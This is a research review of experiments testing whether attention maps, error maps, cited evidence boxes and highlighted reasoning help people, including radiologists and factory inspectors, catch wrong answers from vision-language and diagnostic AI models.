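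Workers did not see Vicki's answer, so they could not verify it against the photograph. They had to judge whether Vicki could handle this kind of picture.

Some workers also saw one of three explanations: an attention map over the photograph and the words of the question, a Grad-CAM map for Vicki's top answer, or a bar chart of Vicki's confidence in its top five answers, with the answers left out. None of the three made a significant difference, with or without feedback after each training photograph on whether Vicki had been right. The result was the same when workers saw the explanations only during training.

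Workers without feedback or explanations were right 62.7% of the time, slightly better than the 58.3% they would have scored by always predicting that Vicki would answer correctly. The feedback itself, given on the 50 training photographs, raised accuracy by 13.1 percentage points. Vicki had consistent quirks, such as naming the most prominent colour in the picture whatever the question referred to, and people could learn these from examples.

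The 280 workers were spread over many conditions and a second task, so the study could have missed a small benefit from the maps. The maps seemed to contain some useful information. A small neural network given the question and a Grad-CAM map correctly predicted whether Vicki would succeed 73.1% of the time, compared with 65% for a network given the question and general features of the image. But these networks had trained on two-thirds of a large set of questions, while workers had seen only 50 photographs. One worker who had both feedback and an explanation commented that "looking at the right spot doesn't always mean she will guess correctly". When Chandrasekaran and colleagues tried the tasks themselves, they had a similar experience and found it easy to see patterns in the explanations that weren't there.

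### When the explanation gives away the answer

Park and colleagues got a much better result with a different kind of explanation. Their system wrote a sentence justifying its answer and drew a heatmap of the supporting evidence. Participants saw the photograph, the question, the correct answer and the explanation, but again not the model's answer, and guessed whether the model had answered correctly. The model was right half the time. In a second version of the task, the model named the activity in a photograph, such as mowing a lawn.

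| What participants saw | Correct guesses, questions | Correct guesses, activities |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 57.5% | 51.5% |
| Text only | 61.5% | 76.5% |
| Heatmap and text, from a system trained on general image descriptions | 66.5% | 72.5% |
| Heatmap and text, from the full system | 70.0% | 80.5% |

The text probably accounts for much of the improvement. The system wrote each sentence to justify the model's answer, even when it was wrong. In one example, the model wrongly answered that a person was vacuuming, and the explanation supported that answer. A participant who knows the correct activity can tell from the explanation that the model was wrong, without looking at the heatmap.

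The study had no group that saw only the heatmap, so it can't show how much the heatmap contributed. Comparing the second and fourth rows doesn't isolate its effect either, because the system with a heatmap also wrote better sentences. A separate part of the system generated the heatmap after the model had chosen its answer, with that answer as one of its inputs. The model had used a different heatmap to choose the answer.

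Chen and colleagues argued that people need some idea of the true answer to recognise a model's error. In this task the researchers supplied the correct answer, so it is very different from everyday use, where someone who already knew the answer would have no need to ask the model.

### A benefit when the model is wrong

Alipour, Schulze and colleagues (2020), in *A Study on Multimodal and Interactive Explanations for Visual Question Answering*, tested attention maps on their own as well as in combination with other explanations. They divided 90 people into six groups of 15. The control group saw only the photograph and the question. The others also saw one of the following:

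- an attention map
- an attention map that they could redraw, to see how the model's answer changed
- a map that marked whole objects
- boxes, a diagram of how the objects were related, and text
- all of these explanations

Participants predicted whether the model would be right, then saw the correct answer, the model's top five answers and its confidence. The researchers left out yes-or-no and counting questions.

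All the groups given explanations predicted more accurately than the control group, but the difference was statistically significant only for questions the model got wrong. This fits the pattern Müller found across studies in which people judge the AI. Some of the gain could come from people becoming more willing to predict failure, though overall accuracy also rose.

The evidence is weaker than the very small p-values (below 0.0001 for wrong answers) suggest. The study's 10,513 predictions came from only 90 people, and the control group's 4,124 came from just 15. Alipour and colleagues used a chi-squared test, which normally treats every prediction as independent, so a few unusually good or bad participants could produce a very small p-value. The boxes, diagrams and text also relied partly on descriptions written by human annotators, so not all the improvement came from information from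 the model itself.

Participants also rated how helpful each explanation was before they made their prediction. When they had rated an explanation as helpful, they predicted better if the model was right and worse if it was wrong. One would expect this if people took a convincing explanation as a sign that the model would succeed.

In a smaller follow-up, *The Impact of Explanations on AI Competency Prediction in VQA* (2020), Alipour, Ray and colleagues asked people to rank four types of question by how well a model handled them. After 100 examples, people's rankings for the better of two models correlated at 0.92 with its real performance if they had seen attention maps, and at 0.61 if they hadn't. For the other model the difference was small (0.81 compared with 0.76). Each group had only ten people. The result suggests that maps can help people learn that a model is worse at counting than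 at recognising actions, though knowing this doesn't tell them whether a particular count is wrong.

### A map in the right place

Attention maps can fail to help people judge a model's answers. In *Knowing What VQA Does Not* (Ray, Cogswell and colleagues, 2021), people who saw attention maps correctly predicted whether a model was right only about 57% of the time. One reason is that they took a map on the relevant part of the picture as a sign that the answer was right, but the model often attended to the right place and still got the answer wrong.

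One case comes from *Attention and Error Map Visualization*, an online demonstration of the maps with 100 randomly chosen questions. The question is "is that orange juice", the model answers "yes", and the correct answer is "no". The attention map marks the drink. (The commentary has the model answering "no" instead, but either way it attended to the drink and got the answer wrong.)

A person checking this answer might first ask whether the model attended to the right part of the image. It did, because the drink is the best place to look. The person must then decide whether the drink is orange juice, and the map doesn't help with that. The same attention weights could have led to "yes" or "no", depending on how the model interpreted the drink's appearance. People who can recognise the drink will catch the error with or without the map, but others may take the map's correct placement as confirmation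 of the answer. A later section considers why good placement is so persuasive.

The demonstration also includes a map that the researchers trained to resemble the areas people mark as relevant. The training made the map more plausible, but people can't use it to detect wrong answers, because it almost always highlights a sensible part of the picture even when the answer is wrong.

The four results are therefore easier to reconcile. Park and colleagues' participants could compare the correct answer with text that hinted at the model's answer. The other studies gave people less information, and attention maps could help only when the model attended to the wrong place. Such cases may have been more common or easier to spot in Alipour and colleagues' experiment, which used only open-ended questions. Chandrasekaran and colleagues included questions such as "Is it raining?", to which Vicki often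 answered "no" whatever the picture showed, so it hardly matters which area the map highlights for those questions.

### Error maps

Ray and colleagues' solution was to add a second heatmap, an error map, which marks the parts of a picture that are likely to cause a mistake. XAITK's *Generating Error Maps and Evaluating Attention and Error Maps*, a page from a toolkit for explaining AI systems, outlines the method. In simplified form, it works like this:

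1. Train a second model to predict whether the question answering model will succeed or fail on a given picture and question.
2. Use Grad-CAM on the second model to find the parts of the picture that most influence its prediction of failure.
3. Show the resulting error map together with the attention map.

In the online demonstration, the researchers also multiply the error map by the second model's predicted probability of failure, so the map fades when that probability is low.

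The two maps are meant to be read together. If the error map is faint, or marks an area the model did not attend to, the answer is probably right. If both maps strongly mark the same area, the model probably attended to the right place but misinterpreted it. In one example, the model answers the question "who uses this bathroom" with "people", but the recorded answer is "patient". The error map strongly marks the area the model attended to.

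When people saw both attention and error maps, their accuracy rose from 57% to 60%. This is better than with attention maps alone, but they still misjudged two answers in five. Error maps add information that attention maps can't contain, because the second model has learned from the first one's mistakes. The improvement may therefore come from the warning itself and have little to do with where it appears. A plain statement that the model will probably fail might have worked as well.

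The demonstration, which lists the second model's prediction for each of the 100 questions, suggests why the improvement was small. The question answering model's answer differed from the recorded one in 45 cases, though a few differences were trivial, such as "kite" for "kites". The second model predicted failure in 27 of those 45 cases, and in nine of the 55 where the answers matched. Its warnings were useful overall, but they depended heavily on the type of question. It predicted failure for all 14 questions about colour, although half of those answers were right. It predicted failure for only one of the 42 yes-or-no questions, which the question answering model had answered correctly, so it missed all 12 errors, including the one about orange juice. These predictions are cruder than the error maps, which also vary in position and strength. Still, a note that the model is unreliable on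 colours could have given users much of the same information.

### What carries over to today's models

The models in these four studies are much weaker than today's vision-language models. The weaker of the two models in Alipour and colleagues' follow-up answered 81% of action questions correctly, but only 46% of counting questions. Vicki could choose from only 1,000 answers and often based its answer on just the first few words of a question.

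People probably read later models' attention maps in the same way, since that depends more on the people than on the model. Later models also still attend to the right place when their answers are wrong. Zhang, Khayatkhoei and colleagues (2025), in *MLLMs Know Where to Look*, tested four vision-language models on questions about text in photographs. The models attended to the relevant text about equally strongly whether their answers were right or wrong. They often answered wrongly because they couldn't make out the details. When the researchers added an enlarged crop of the relevant area, one model, LLaVA-1.5, improved from 39% to 70% accuracy on the smallest text.

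Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing but Not Believing*, also found that models can attend to the right part of an image and still answer wrongly, and they found this in several model families. They suggest that patterns a model learned from text can override what is in the picture. In one of their examples, a model read the brand name "logitech" and added "nano receiver", probably because the two often appear together in its training text. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025) describes a similar failure with altered pictures, such as animals with three legs. The model attended to the altered detail but still gave a wrong count, apparently because it had memorised facts about normal animals.

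The sharpness of the map is no better as a warning of a wrong answer. In *Where Reliability Lives in Vision–Language Models*, Mann, Saravanan and colleagues (2026) examined 3,090 answers from three small open models and found almost no correlation (−0.01) between correctness and how spread out the attention was. The attended areas did affect the answers, since hiding the most attended 30% of the picture lowered accuracy by 8 to 11 percentage points in the two models for which they report it. Whether the model gave the same answer when asked ten times was a much better guide to correctness, with a correlation of 0.43.

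Attention maps have also become harder to define. Older models had one main set of weights over the picture, but newer ones have many layers, each with its own. In Liu and colleagues' examples, attention was spread almost evenly in the first layer and concentrated on the evidence only in the deeper layers. To show users a single map, a designer has to choose which layers to include, and that choice can determine whether the map looks convincing. Many current systems avoid this choice by having the model cite a box or a passage instead.

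Other models may differ from Vicki in how often they make errors and what kind they make. Vicki's mistakes were common and often absurd, so people could learn to predict them from 50 examples. People get much less practice with a model that is rarely wrong, and its remaining errors may not follow such an obvious pattern.

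## What happens when an answer cites a box or a passage as its source?

A cited source seems easier to check than an attention map. People can read a line that a model has boxed in a contract, whereas with an attention map they have to work out what the model did with the marked area. Vision-language models still often put their boxes in the wrong place, though, and even a well-placed box doesn't reliably show whether the answer is right. In the closest controlled experiment with people, which used text rather than images, highlights made checking faster, but people also accepted many more wrong answers.

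### How models attach boxes, and how often they miss

A model can place its citations inside the answer. In *ViDoRe V3*, Loison, Macé and colleagues (2026) gave models pages from professional documents and asked them to answer questions, inserting the coordinates of the supporting regions as they wrote. Other systems look for the source separately. In *DocAttriBench*, De Grandis, Cappelletti and colleagues (2026) compared three versions of the task on single pages. The model either gave an answer and a box together, found the evidence without answering, or found the evidence for a correct answer that the researchers supplied.

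Knowing the correct answer helped Qwen3-VL-32B, the best general-purpose model tested, surprisingly little in locating the evidence. It scored about 40% for its boxes when it also had to answer, 44% when it only had to find the evidence, and 47% when it already had the correct answer.

Even people disagree about where a box should go. For some pages, Loison and colleagues had two or three annotators mark the evidence. They compared each pair of annotators by dividing the area both had marked by the area either had marked. The average was 0.50, the same score as two equal-sized boxes that share two-thirds of their area. Annotators usually agreed on the relevant content, but some drew tight boxes and others included the surrounding text.

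The models did far worse. On F1, a related measure of overlap where 1 is a perfect match, annotators scored 0.60 against each other. Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B scored 0.089 and Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.065, even though the researchers compared each model with whichever annotator it matched best. Qwen drew boxes on only about 40% of the pages where people had marked evidence, and Gemini on about 37%.

Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) found better results for some newer models in *CiteVQA*, which used 1,897 questions about PDFs averaging 40.6 pages. The evidence consisted of whole page elements, such as paragraphs or tables, so the exact edges of a box mattered less than in ViDoRe V3. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview found 66.0% of the necessary evidence, and its answer and citation were both right 76.0% of the time, so a citation could evidently count as right without covering all the evidence. GPT-5.4 scored slightly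 higher than Gemini on its answers (87.1 out of 100, compared with 86.1), but it found only 31.0% of the evidence and got both the answer and citation right 59.0% of the time. Qwen3.6-Plus scored 85.9 on its answers but got both right only 17.5% of the time.

The share of evidence found can also make a model that cites too much look better than it is. A model that boxed every paragraph would find all the evidence but save the reader no work. *Evidence Attribution in Visual Document Understanding without Coordinates or Region Labels* (2026) notes that the share cannot fall as a model adds boxes, so one also needs to know how many of the boxes are relevant.

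*RAPTOR+* (2026) describes a more deceptive failure by Claude Opus 4.6, which read cancer referral forms accurately and supplied boxes for 81.9% of the fields, but put almost all the boxes in the wrong place. Some smaller models left the boxes out, which at least makes it obvious that there is no source to check.

The newest models can probably do better than these results. In Hodan and colleagues' test, Opus 5.5 was far better than Opus 4.6 at locating objects, though finding a paragraph that supports an answer is probably harder than finding an object from its description.

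### Right boxes with wrong answers

People could use a misplaced box as a warning if models usually put the box in the right place for right answers and in the wrong place for wrong ones. De Grandis and colleagues report how often the answer was right, how well the box matched, and how often both were right, which makes it possible to check this. If the accuracy of the answer and the box were unrelated, the third figure would be close to the product of the first two.

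| Averages over seven test sets | Answer right | Box score | Both right | Both right if unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 60% | 15% | 9% | 9% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B after training to place boxes | 59% | 66% | 37% | 38% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 64% | 40% | 25% | 26% |

The last two columns are almost identical. For these models, a well-placed box told people next to nothing about whether the answer was right.

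This calculation is rough because the box score is an F1 score, which only approximates the share of answers with a correct box. Software also graded the answers and chose most of the reference boxes, and any mistakes it made would make a real relationship look weaker.

The first two rows compare a model before and after the researchers trained it to place its boxes better. Training greatly improved the boxes but not the answers, so the share of answers that were wrong but had a correct box rose from about 6% to about 29%. Most of the model's wrong answers had a box around the correct evidence after training, whereas most had a wrong box or none before.

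Similar mismatches occur with photographs. *GAVEL* (2026) tests whether models can find and box errors in image captions. In some of its examples, a model draws a plausible box but gives a partly incorrect explanation.

A box around the right evidence can help readers catch a wrong answer. If the model misread a number, readers can see the correct one in the box. The box is more likely to mislead them when the model copied a fact correctly but misused it, or when the answer also needed evidence from outside the box.

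### Reading the answer only from the box

One way to connect the box to the answer is to prevent the model from seeing anything else. Indrehus, Duric and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Self-Explainable Document Visual Question Answering with Chain-of-Explanation Predictions*, built a system called CoExVQA that does this in five steps:

1. Add the question to the image of the page, divide the image into patches, and describe each patch with a list of numbers.
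2. Predict a heatmap that scores each patch from 0 to 1 for its relevance to the question.
3. Adjust the descriptions using the heatmap, and predict a box around the answer.
4. Crop the page to the box and enlarge the crop.
5. Read the answer from the crop alone.

This makes the box faithful, but it doesn't explain why the system chose that part of the page. The system can also give an answer that isn't in the box. In one example, someone asks for the total of a bill, which is 262.05. The system answers "$1,000.00", even though the box contains no readable text.

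This design makes answers much less accurate. On DocVQA, a standard collection of questions about documents, CoExVQA scored 0.43 for how closely its answers matched the correct text, compared with 0.77 for the model it was built on. On a larger collection, its answers were exactly right 61% of the time, compared with 80%.

In return, the position of the box is a much better sign of whether the answer is right than it was in De Grandis and colleagues' tests. On DocVQA, the box covered 70% of the correct area on average when the answer was right and 13% when it was wrong. This follows largely from the design, since a system that can read only what is in the box will usually fail if the box is in the wrong place.

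### What 17 people could tell from the boxes

Indrehus and colleagues tested CoExVQA's highlights with 17 volunteers, 11 of them students. The study produced 204 responses, half from each of two tasks.

In the first task, participants saw six questions with the system's answers, heatmaps and boxes, and judged whether each answer was right. They correctly identified 88% of the right answers and 91% of the wrong ones, with almost no bias toward accepting answers. Their sensitivity (d′) was about 2.5, far above the 1.3 to 1.6 that Nguyen and colleagues' participants reached on everyday pictures.

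In the second task, participants saw six more pages with highlights but without the system's answers, and tried to answer the questions themselves. They answered correctly 88% of the time when the system had been right and 15% of the time when it had been wrong. Indrehus and colleagues conclude that the highlights help people verify answers "without inducing blind trust".

The study can't support that conclusion because nobody judged the same answers without highlights. The highlights may have helped, done nothing or made people more trusting. Participants could see the whole page, and many questions about documents are easy for anyone who can read. Someone who is asked for the name of a university, for example, can look for it on the page.

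The first task also had only six answers, two of them wrong, so the rate of 0.91 comes from 17 people judging the same two mistakes. A different pair of mistakes could have given a very different result.

Those mistakes also seem to have been easy to spot. Participants rated the quality of the boxes at 6.2 out of 7 for right answers and 2.9 for wrong ones, which fits the coverage figures of 70% and 13%. This suggests that people could reject the wrong answers because the boxes were visibly in the wrong place. The study therefore provides little evidence about wrong answers with convincing boxes, which are most likely to cause blind trust.

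The second task doesn't fill this gap. A misplaced box usually doesn't contain the answer, so it's unsurprising that people couldn't recover the answer from it. Participants also didn't see the system's answer, so they couldn't trust it too much. They said they would double-check answers even when the evidence looked strong, rating this statement 5.8 out of 7, but the study didn't test whether they actually would.

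Two of CoExVQA's own mistakes would make better tests. In one, the question asks for the cost of publications in 1987. The box is in the right place, but the system misreads 10,596 as 10,646. A careful person would probably catch this faster with the box than without it. In the other, the correct answer is "Philip Morris U.S.A.", which appears at the top of the page. The system boxed a plausible line lower down instead and copied part of a title about Virginia Slims. The text in the box agrees with the answer, so a person who only compares the two will accept it. To catch the mistake, they have to reread the question and check the rest of the page.

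### The same answers with and without highlights

The closest controlled test is in *HoT* (Highlighted Chain of Thought), by Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues (2025). In this method, a language model repeats the question with tags around the key facts, then writes out its reasoning with matching tags wherever it uses one of them. Software turns the tags into coloured highlights, so a reader can trace a number in the solution back to the question.

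The researchers recruited 63 students and asked each of them to check ten answers to arithmetic problems or questions about a short passage. Half the answers in the pool were wrong. Some students saw the highlights, and others saw the same text without them. Students had up to two minutes per answer and couldn't use scratch paper or outside sources.

| | Without highlights | With highlights |
|---|---|---|
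| Average time per answer | 62.38 seconds | 47.26 seconds |
| Accuracy on right answers | 78.82% | 84.48% |
| Accuracy on wrong answers | 72.21% | 54.83% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.39 | 1.14 |
| Acceptance bias (c) | −0.11 | −0.45 |

With highlights, people spent about a quarter less time checking answers and recognised more of the right ones, but they also accepted 45% of the wrong answers, up from 28%. The last two rows, calculated from the published averages, show that people became much more willing to accept answers and somewhat worse at telling right from wrong.

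Those two rows are approximate because they use group averages rather than a separate calculation for each person. People differed widely, and a d′ calculated from pooled rates can differ from the average person's d′.

The harm is better established than the benefit. The 17-point fall on wrong answers is about 2.6 times its standard error. The gain of almost six points on right answers is only about 0.9 times its standard error, so it could easily be due to chance. Both estimates assume that the groups were about equal in size and that the published spreads describe differences between people.

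The way timeouts were scored makes the benefit look even less certain. When a student ran out of time, Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues recorded the student's judgment of the model's answer as "incorrect", which counted as a success if the model was wrong and a failure if it was right. Students without highlights were slower, so they probably ran out of time more often.

Suppose this happened on 10% of the answers without highlights and on none of those with them. If we exclude these cases, people without highlights would have accepted about 88% of right answers, more than the group with highlights did, so the benefit of highlights would disappear. They would have accepted about 31% of wrong answers, still well below the 45% with highlights, so most of the harm would remain.

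### When the trade-off pays

Taken at face value, the published figures show that highlights raised people's accuracy by 5.66 points when the model was right and lowered it by 17.38 points when the model was wrong. By the break-even rule from the first section, highlights raise overall accuracy only if the model is right more than about 75% of the time. If accepting a wrong answer is twice as bad as rejecting a right one, the threshold rises to about 86%.

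If a model is right 90% of the time, highlights would raise people's overall accuracy in judging its answers by about 3.4 points. Out of 1,000 answers, people would reject about 140 right ones instead of 191, but accept 45 wrong ones instead of 28.

Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues make a similar calculation for 17 sets of questions and estimate that highlights would raise people's accuracy by 3.3 points on average. Part of that gain comes from the models themselves, which often answered more accurately when they had to tag the facts. On one set of algebra problems, for example, tagging raised Gemini 1.5 Flash's accuracy from 81% to 96%, and the researchers estimate that people's accuracy would rise by 5.8 points. If the model's accuracy had stayed at 81%, the highlights would have added only about 1.4 points.

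The estimates turn negative for all five models on SpartQA, a set of questions about how objects are arranged. With tagging, the models answered 59% to 72% of these questions correctly, which is below the break-even accuracy.

Model accuracy on questions about real documents can also fall below the threshold. In Loison and colleagues' main tests, models answered from pages found by a search system. The most accurate model, GPT-5.2, was right 66.7% of the time overall and 54.1% on the harder questions. If boxes affected people the way the text highlights did, they would have made people less accurate at checking these answers. Newer models may well exceed the threshold on the same questions, but people will still use them on harder ones.

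### What carries over from text to images

The mistakes that students accepted in the text experiment suggest why highlights can mislead. One question was how many field goals a kicker made in the fourth quarter. The passage describes three, of 46, 19 and 37 yards. The model counted only the first two, answered "2", and didn't highlight the third. Someone who checked only the highlighted text would find no error in the answer.

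In another case, a man has 90 yen towards a music festival that costs 420 yen, and a youth club will pay a fifth of the cost. The model correctly worked out that the club would pay 84 yen, but it didn't subtract this amount, so it answered that he still needed 330 yen instead of 246. The model had highlighted the right facts, but a highlight can't mark a step that the model left out.

Boxes on images have the same weakness. They can show where a fact came from, but not that the model overlooked another fact or drew the wrong conclusion. Boxes may also increase acceptance, since one kind of heatmap had a similar effect in Nguyen and colleagues' earlier experiment with dog photographs.

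The size of the effect could be quite different for images. A language model can easily copy a phrase from a short question, so its highlights will usually match real text. Boxes on pages are much less reliable, and an obviously misplaced box can make people wary, as CoExVQA's boxes seem to have done. The size of the effect may therefore change as models get better at placing boxes.

Long documents also require more searching. The students had everything they needed on the screen and could check an answer without highlights, though more slowly. In a 40-page PDF, a person without a box might never find the relevant table. A box could let them check the answer instead of accepting or rejecting it on a hunch. This is the best reason to expect boxes to work better on long documents than highlights did on short texts.

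Boxes are less useful for checking answers about photographs than answers about documents. The text in a box on a document can directly contradict the answer, but a box around a bird is little help to people who don't know the species. A box can still help people find a small object in a crowded picture, though many objects in photographs are easy to find without one.

### Flawed reasoning beside an image

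Many vision-language models also write out their reasoning, and people can miss flaws in it even when they can see the image. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, had 800 people each judge one case, which consisted of an image, a short description of a moral situation and a model's verdict on whether the behaviour was acceptable. The researchers started with sound reasoning from GPT-4V and edited some of it to leave out an important step, contradict itself or include an invented detail.

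They then asked whether the reasoning contained an error:

| Reasoning shown | People who reported an error |
|---|---|
| No deliberate error | 15.5% |
| Missing step | 39.4% |
| Contradiction | 69.0% |
| Invented detail | 66.3% |

People missed most of the omissions, which were also the most common type of error when the researchers examined reasoning from six vision-language models. In the field goal example, too, the problem was a fact the model left out. A box might help people notice an invented detail, because they could look for it in the marked area, but it would help much less with noticing an omission.

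Park, Deng and colleagues also varied the tone of the reasoning. Compared with a neutral tone, phrases such as "without doubt" lowered the odds of people reporting an error by about 39%, but had no clear effect on how much they agreed with the verdict or trusted the model. The experiment had no boxes, and moral verdicts are harder to mark right or wrong than answers about a document. The experiment also measured how well people spotted flaws in reasoning, which can be present even when the final answer is right.

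### The missing experiment

No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have shown people the same answers from a vision-language model with and without the boxes it cited. Such an experiment would need enough wrong answers with well-placed boxes, because these are common and people are most likely to misjudge them. It would also need to compare errors from misread text with errors from missing evidence, since a box could make one kind easier to detect and the other harder.

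The nearest equivalent used models instead of people as checkers. *Verification Mirage* (2026) took 40 medical images, each with one box drawn by the dataset's creators, and asked about the horizontal or vertical position of the box's centre. Five models judged two opposite answers for each image, in some conditions with facts derived from the box. The models got better at telling right answers from wrong ones when the facts directly settled the question, but other correct facts about the image didn't reliably help.

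## Do heatmaps and boxes help doctors and inspectors overrule a wrong AI?

Several research teams have tested whether highlights help doctors and factory inspectors check AI results. In one experiment, heatmaps helped factory workers overrule almost all of an AI's mistakes. Radiologists in a matching experiment also became more accurate with heatmaps, but they overruled slightly fewer of the AI's mistakes. Other medical studies mostly found no clear effect on how doctors handle wrong advice, or weren't designed to measure one.

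### Circuit boards and chest X-rays

*Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024) reports much the same experiment in two professions. At a Siemens factory in Switzerland, 48 workers looked at 200 pictures of printed circuit boards and approved or rejected each one. Online, 113 radiologists in the United States decided whether each of 50 chest X-rays showed a lung lesion, an abnormal spot that may be cancer.

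All participants saw an AI score from 0 to 100. They knew that a score below 90 suggested a defect or a lesion, and that the AI could make mistakes. Some, picked at random, also saw a heatmap. Because both groups had the same scores, any difference between them comes from the heatmap.

| | Workers, score only | Workers, score and heatmap | Radiologists, score only | Radiologists, score and heatmap |
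|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 79.1% | 83.8% |
| Defects or lesions found | 82.0% | 93.0% | 90.4% | 90.4% |
| Right AI predictions followed | 93.5% | 98.6% | 72.4% | 82.1% |
| Wrong AI predictions overruled | 86.4% | 96.9% | 57.7% | 50.8% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 2.61 | 4.06 | 0.79 | 0.94 |
| Acceptance bias (c) | −0.21 | −0.17 | −0.20 | −0.45 |

Balanced accuracy is the average of two rates: the share of faulty items that people catch and the share of good items that they pass. This keeps the good items from dominating the score, since only 28 of the boards had a defect and only seven of the X-rays showed a lesion. The last two rows are calculated from the published averages.

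In the factory study, workers with heatmaps followed more of the AI's right predictions and overruled more of its wrong ones. They took no longer, at about five seconds per board. They were much better at telling right predictions from wrong ones, and no more inclined to accept the AI's predictions overall.

However, the figure for wrong predictions is based on only five boards. The AI alone found 92.9% of the defects and had a balanced accuracy of 95.6%, which works out at two missed defects and three false alarms. Every worker judged these same five mistakes, so the improvement from 86.4% to 96.9% amounts to about half a board per worker. The improvement is statistically significant, but a different five mistakes might have been harder to spot.

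Most of the extra defects that workers found with heatmaps were ones the AI had already flagged. Based on the published rates, workers who saw only the score let through four or five of the 26 defects that the AI had caught, while those with heatmaps let through about two. This makes sense because a worker who sees a low score but can't find anything wrong has to decide whether to believe the score, and a heatmap shows them where to look.

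The radiologists' results are more mixed. Both groups found 90.4% of the lesions, so the whole gain came from fewer false alarms. Radiologists without heatmaps reported a lesion on about 32% of the X-rays that had none, compared with about 23% for those with heatmaps. That would mean fewer unnecessary follow-up scans.

But the heatmaps didn't help radiologists overrule the AI. The AI again made five mistakes, two missed lesions and three false alarms. Radiologists with heatmaps overruled 50.8% of them, compared with 57.7% for those without. The difference is about a third of an X-ray per radiologist and could easily be chance, but there is no sign of the improvement seen in the factory. Senoner and colleagues attribute their results to heatmaps making experts more likely both to follow right predictions and to overrule wrong ones. Their figures support both claims for the factory workers,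 but for the radiologists they support only the claim about following right predictions.

By the break-even rule, heatmaps like these raise radiologists' overall accuracy if the AI is right more than about 42% of the time. The AI was right on 90% of the X-rays, well above that threshold, so the heatmaps improved overall accuracy. The radiologists' sensitivity also rose a little, but their readiness to accept the AI's predictions changed more.

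### False alarms are hard to dismiss

A rough calculation suggests that radiologists with heatmaps accepted a larger share of the AI's false alarms than of its misses. To find 90.4% of the seven lesions, they must have caught at least two-thirds of the lesions the AI missed. Given how many of its mistakes they overruled in total, they can have dismissed at most about 40% of its false alarms. A heatmap on a false alarm gives a doctor a particular shadow to worry about, and it is hard to be sure that a shadow is harmless.

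An earlier experiment with eye doctors found a similar weakness. In Sayres, Taly and colleagues (2019), *Using a Deep Learning Algorithm and Integrated Gradients Explanation to Assist Grading*, ten ophthalmologists graded 1,796 photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, which is eye damage caused by diabetes, on a five-level scale starting at "no disease". They graded some photographs without AI help, some with a chart of the AI's predicted grades, and some with both the chart and a heatmap.

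*Using a deep learning algorithm and integrated gradient explanation to assist grading* (Taly, Joseph and colleagues, 2019) gives a different summary of the same experiment, with nine doctors and 1,804 photographs. It also reports the share of diseased eyes that doctors graded exactly right, shown in the first row below.

| | Doctor alone | With AI grades | With AI grades and heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|
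| Diseased eyes given exactly the right grade | 47.5% | 56.9% | 61.5% |
| Moderate or worse disease detected | 79.4% | 87.5% | 88.7% |
| No disease or mild disease correctly ruled below moderate | 96.6% | 96.1% | 95.5% |

On diseased eyes, doctors who saw both grades and heatmaps did better than the AI, which chose exactly the right grade 57.5% of the time. But on healthy eyes, the same combination made doctors less accurate (p = 0.006). "No disease" is the lowest grade, so the added errors were overdiagnoses.

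These results are split by whether the patient had the disease, not by whether the AI was right, so they don't show how often doctors overruled a wrong grade. The drop on healthy eyes still matters a lot for screening, where most patients are healthy. It may happen because heatmaps can have bright spots even when there is nothing to find, and doctors who look closely at those spots possibly mistake them for early disease.

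For most photographs, the heatmap did not improve the grades. The exceptions Taly and colleagues list are diseased eyes where the AI was uncertain, poor-quality photographs, and advanced cases with signs that doctors often missed, such as laser treatment scars. A heatmap can help with these scars because they are easy to overlook, but an eye doctor will readily recognise one once it is pointed out.

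### Knowing where to look without knowing the answer

Mammograms are a harder test because radiologists have to grade a suspicious area as well as find it. On the grading scale, BI-RADS, 2 means a harmless finding and 5 means cancer is very likely. In *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions*, Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues (2023) asked 92 radiologists to grade both breasts in 15 cases, with suggestions the radiologists believed came from a real AI. The researchers deliberately made eight of the 30 suggestions wrong, six by one grade and two by two grades.

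The AI's suggestions strongly influenced the radiologists, who chose the right grade 78% of the time when the suggestion was right but only 28% of the time when it was wrong. On average, their mistakes also matched the AI's in size and direction. The study had no group without an AI, so some of the gap could exist because the AI was wrong on harder cases, but that would hardly explain why the radiologists' mistakes were so similar to the AI's.

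In one part of the study, some radiologists saw only the AI's suggestion, some could also open a heatmap, and some could open both a heatmap and a chart of features such as the shape and density of a mass. The three groups' errors did not differ significantly. This is fairly weak evidence of no effect, though, because the 92 radiologists were split into seven groups that averaged about 13 people each. The other four groups tested videos meant to change radiologists' attitude to AI.

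The radiologists opened the heatmaps in 83% of the cases where they could, usually before looking at the AI's suggestion. This differs from the behaviour Buçinca and colleagues warned about, in which people skip an explanation when they are making the decision themselves.

A better explanation is that the heatmaps couldn't show whether the suggested grade was right. A senior radiologist had drawn them by hand around the areas most likely to be abnormal, so they could mark the right place even when the grade was wrong. Their colours, from green to red, gave a rough idea of how suspicious an area was, but a doctor choosing between grades 3 and 4 still had to judge the tissue. Because the maps were hand-drawn, the experiment also didn't test any real saliency method.

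Real heatmaps are often in the wrong place even when the diagnosis is right. In *Reporting radiographers' interaction with Artificial Intelligence* (Rainey, Bond and colleagues, 2024), 12 British radiographers with postgraduate training in writing diagnoses examined X-rays of arms, hands and shoulders. They marked any abnormality before seeing a Grad-CAM heatmap, and then saw the AI's diagnosis of "pathology" or "no pathology".

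In 144 judgements on images where a radiographer had seen something abnormal, the heatmap matched none of the areas the radiographer had marked 45.8% of the time, and matched them completely only 22.2% of the time. Yet the AI's diagnosis agreed with the radiographers' majority view on 26 of the 30 examinations. Someone who treated every misplaced heatmap as a warning would therefore have rejected many diagnoses that experts agreed with. De Grandis and colleagues found a similar pattern with boxes on documents, where the position of the box was almost no help in telling whether the answer was right.

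The radiographers mostly stuck to their own opinions. They said they would change their diagnosis because of the AI in only two of 216 responses, and that they might in 35. This protects them from bad advice, but it also leaves little room for a heatmap to help. The study can't show whether they were right to keep their diagnoses, because it took their own majority view as the correct one.

### Gains that come from agreeing

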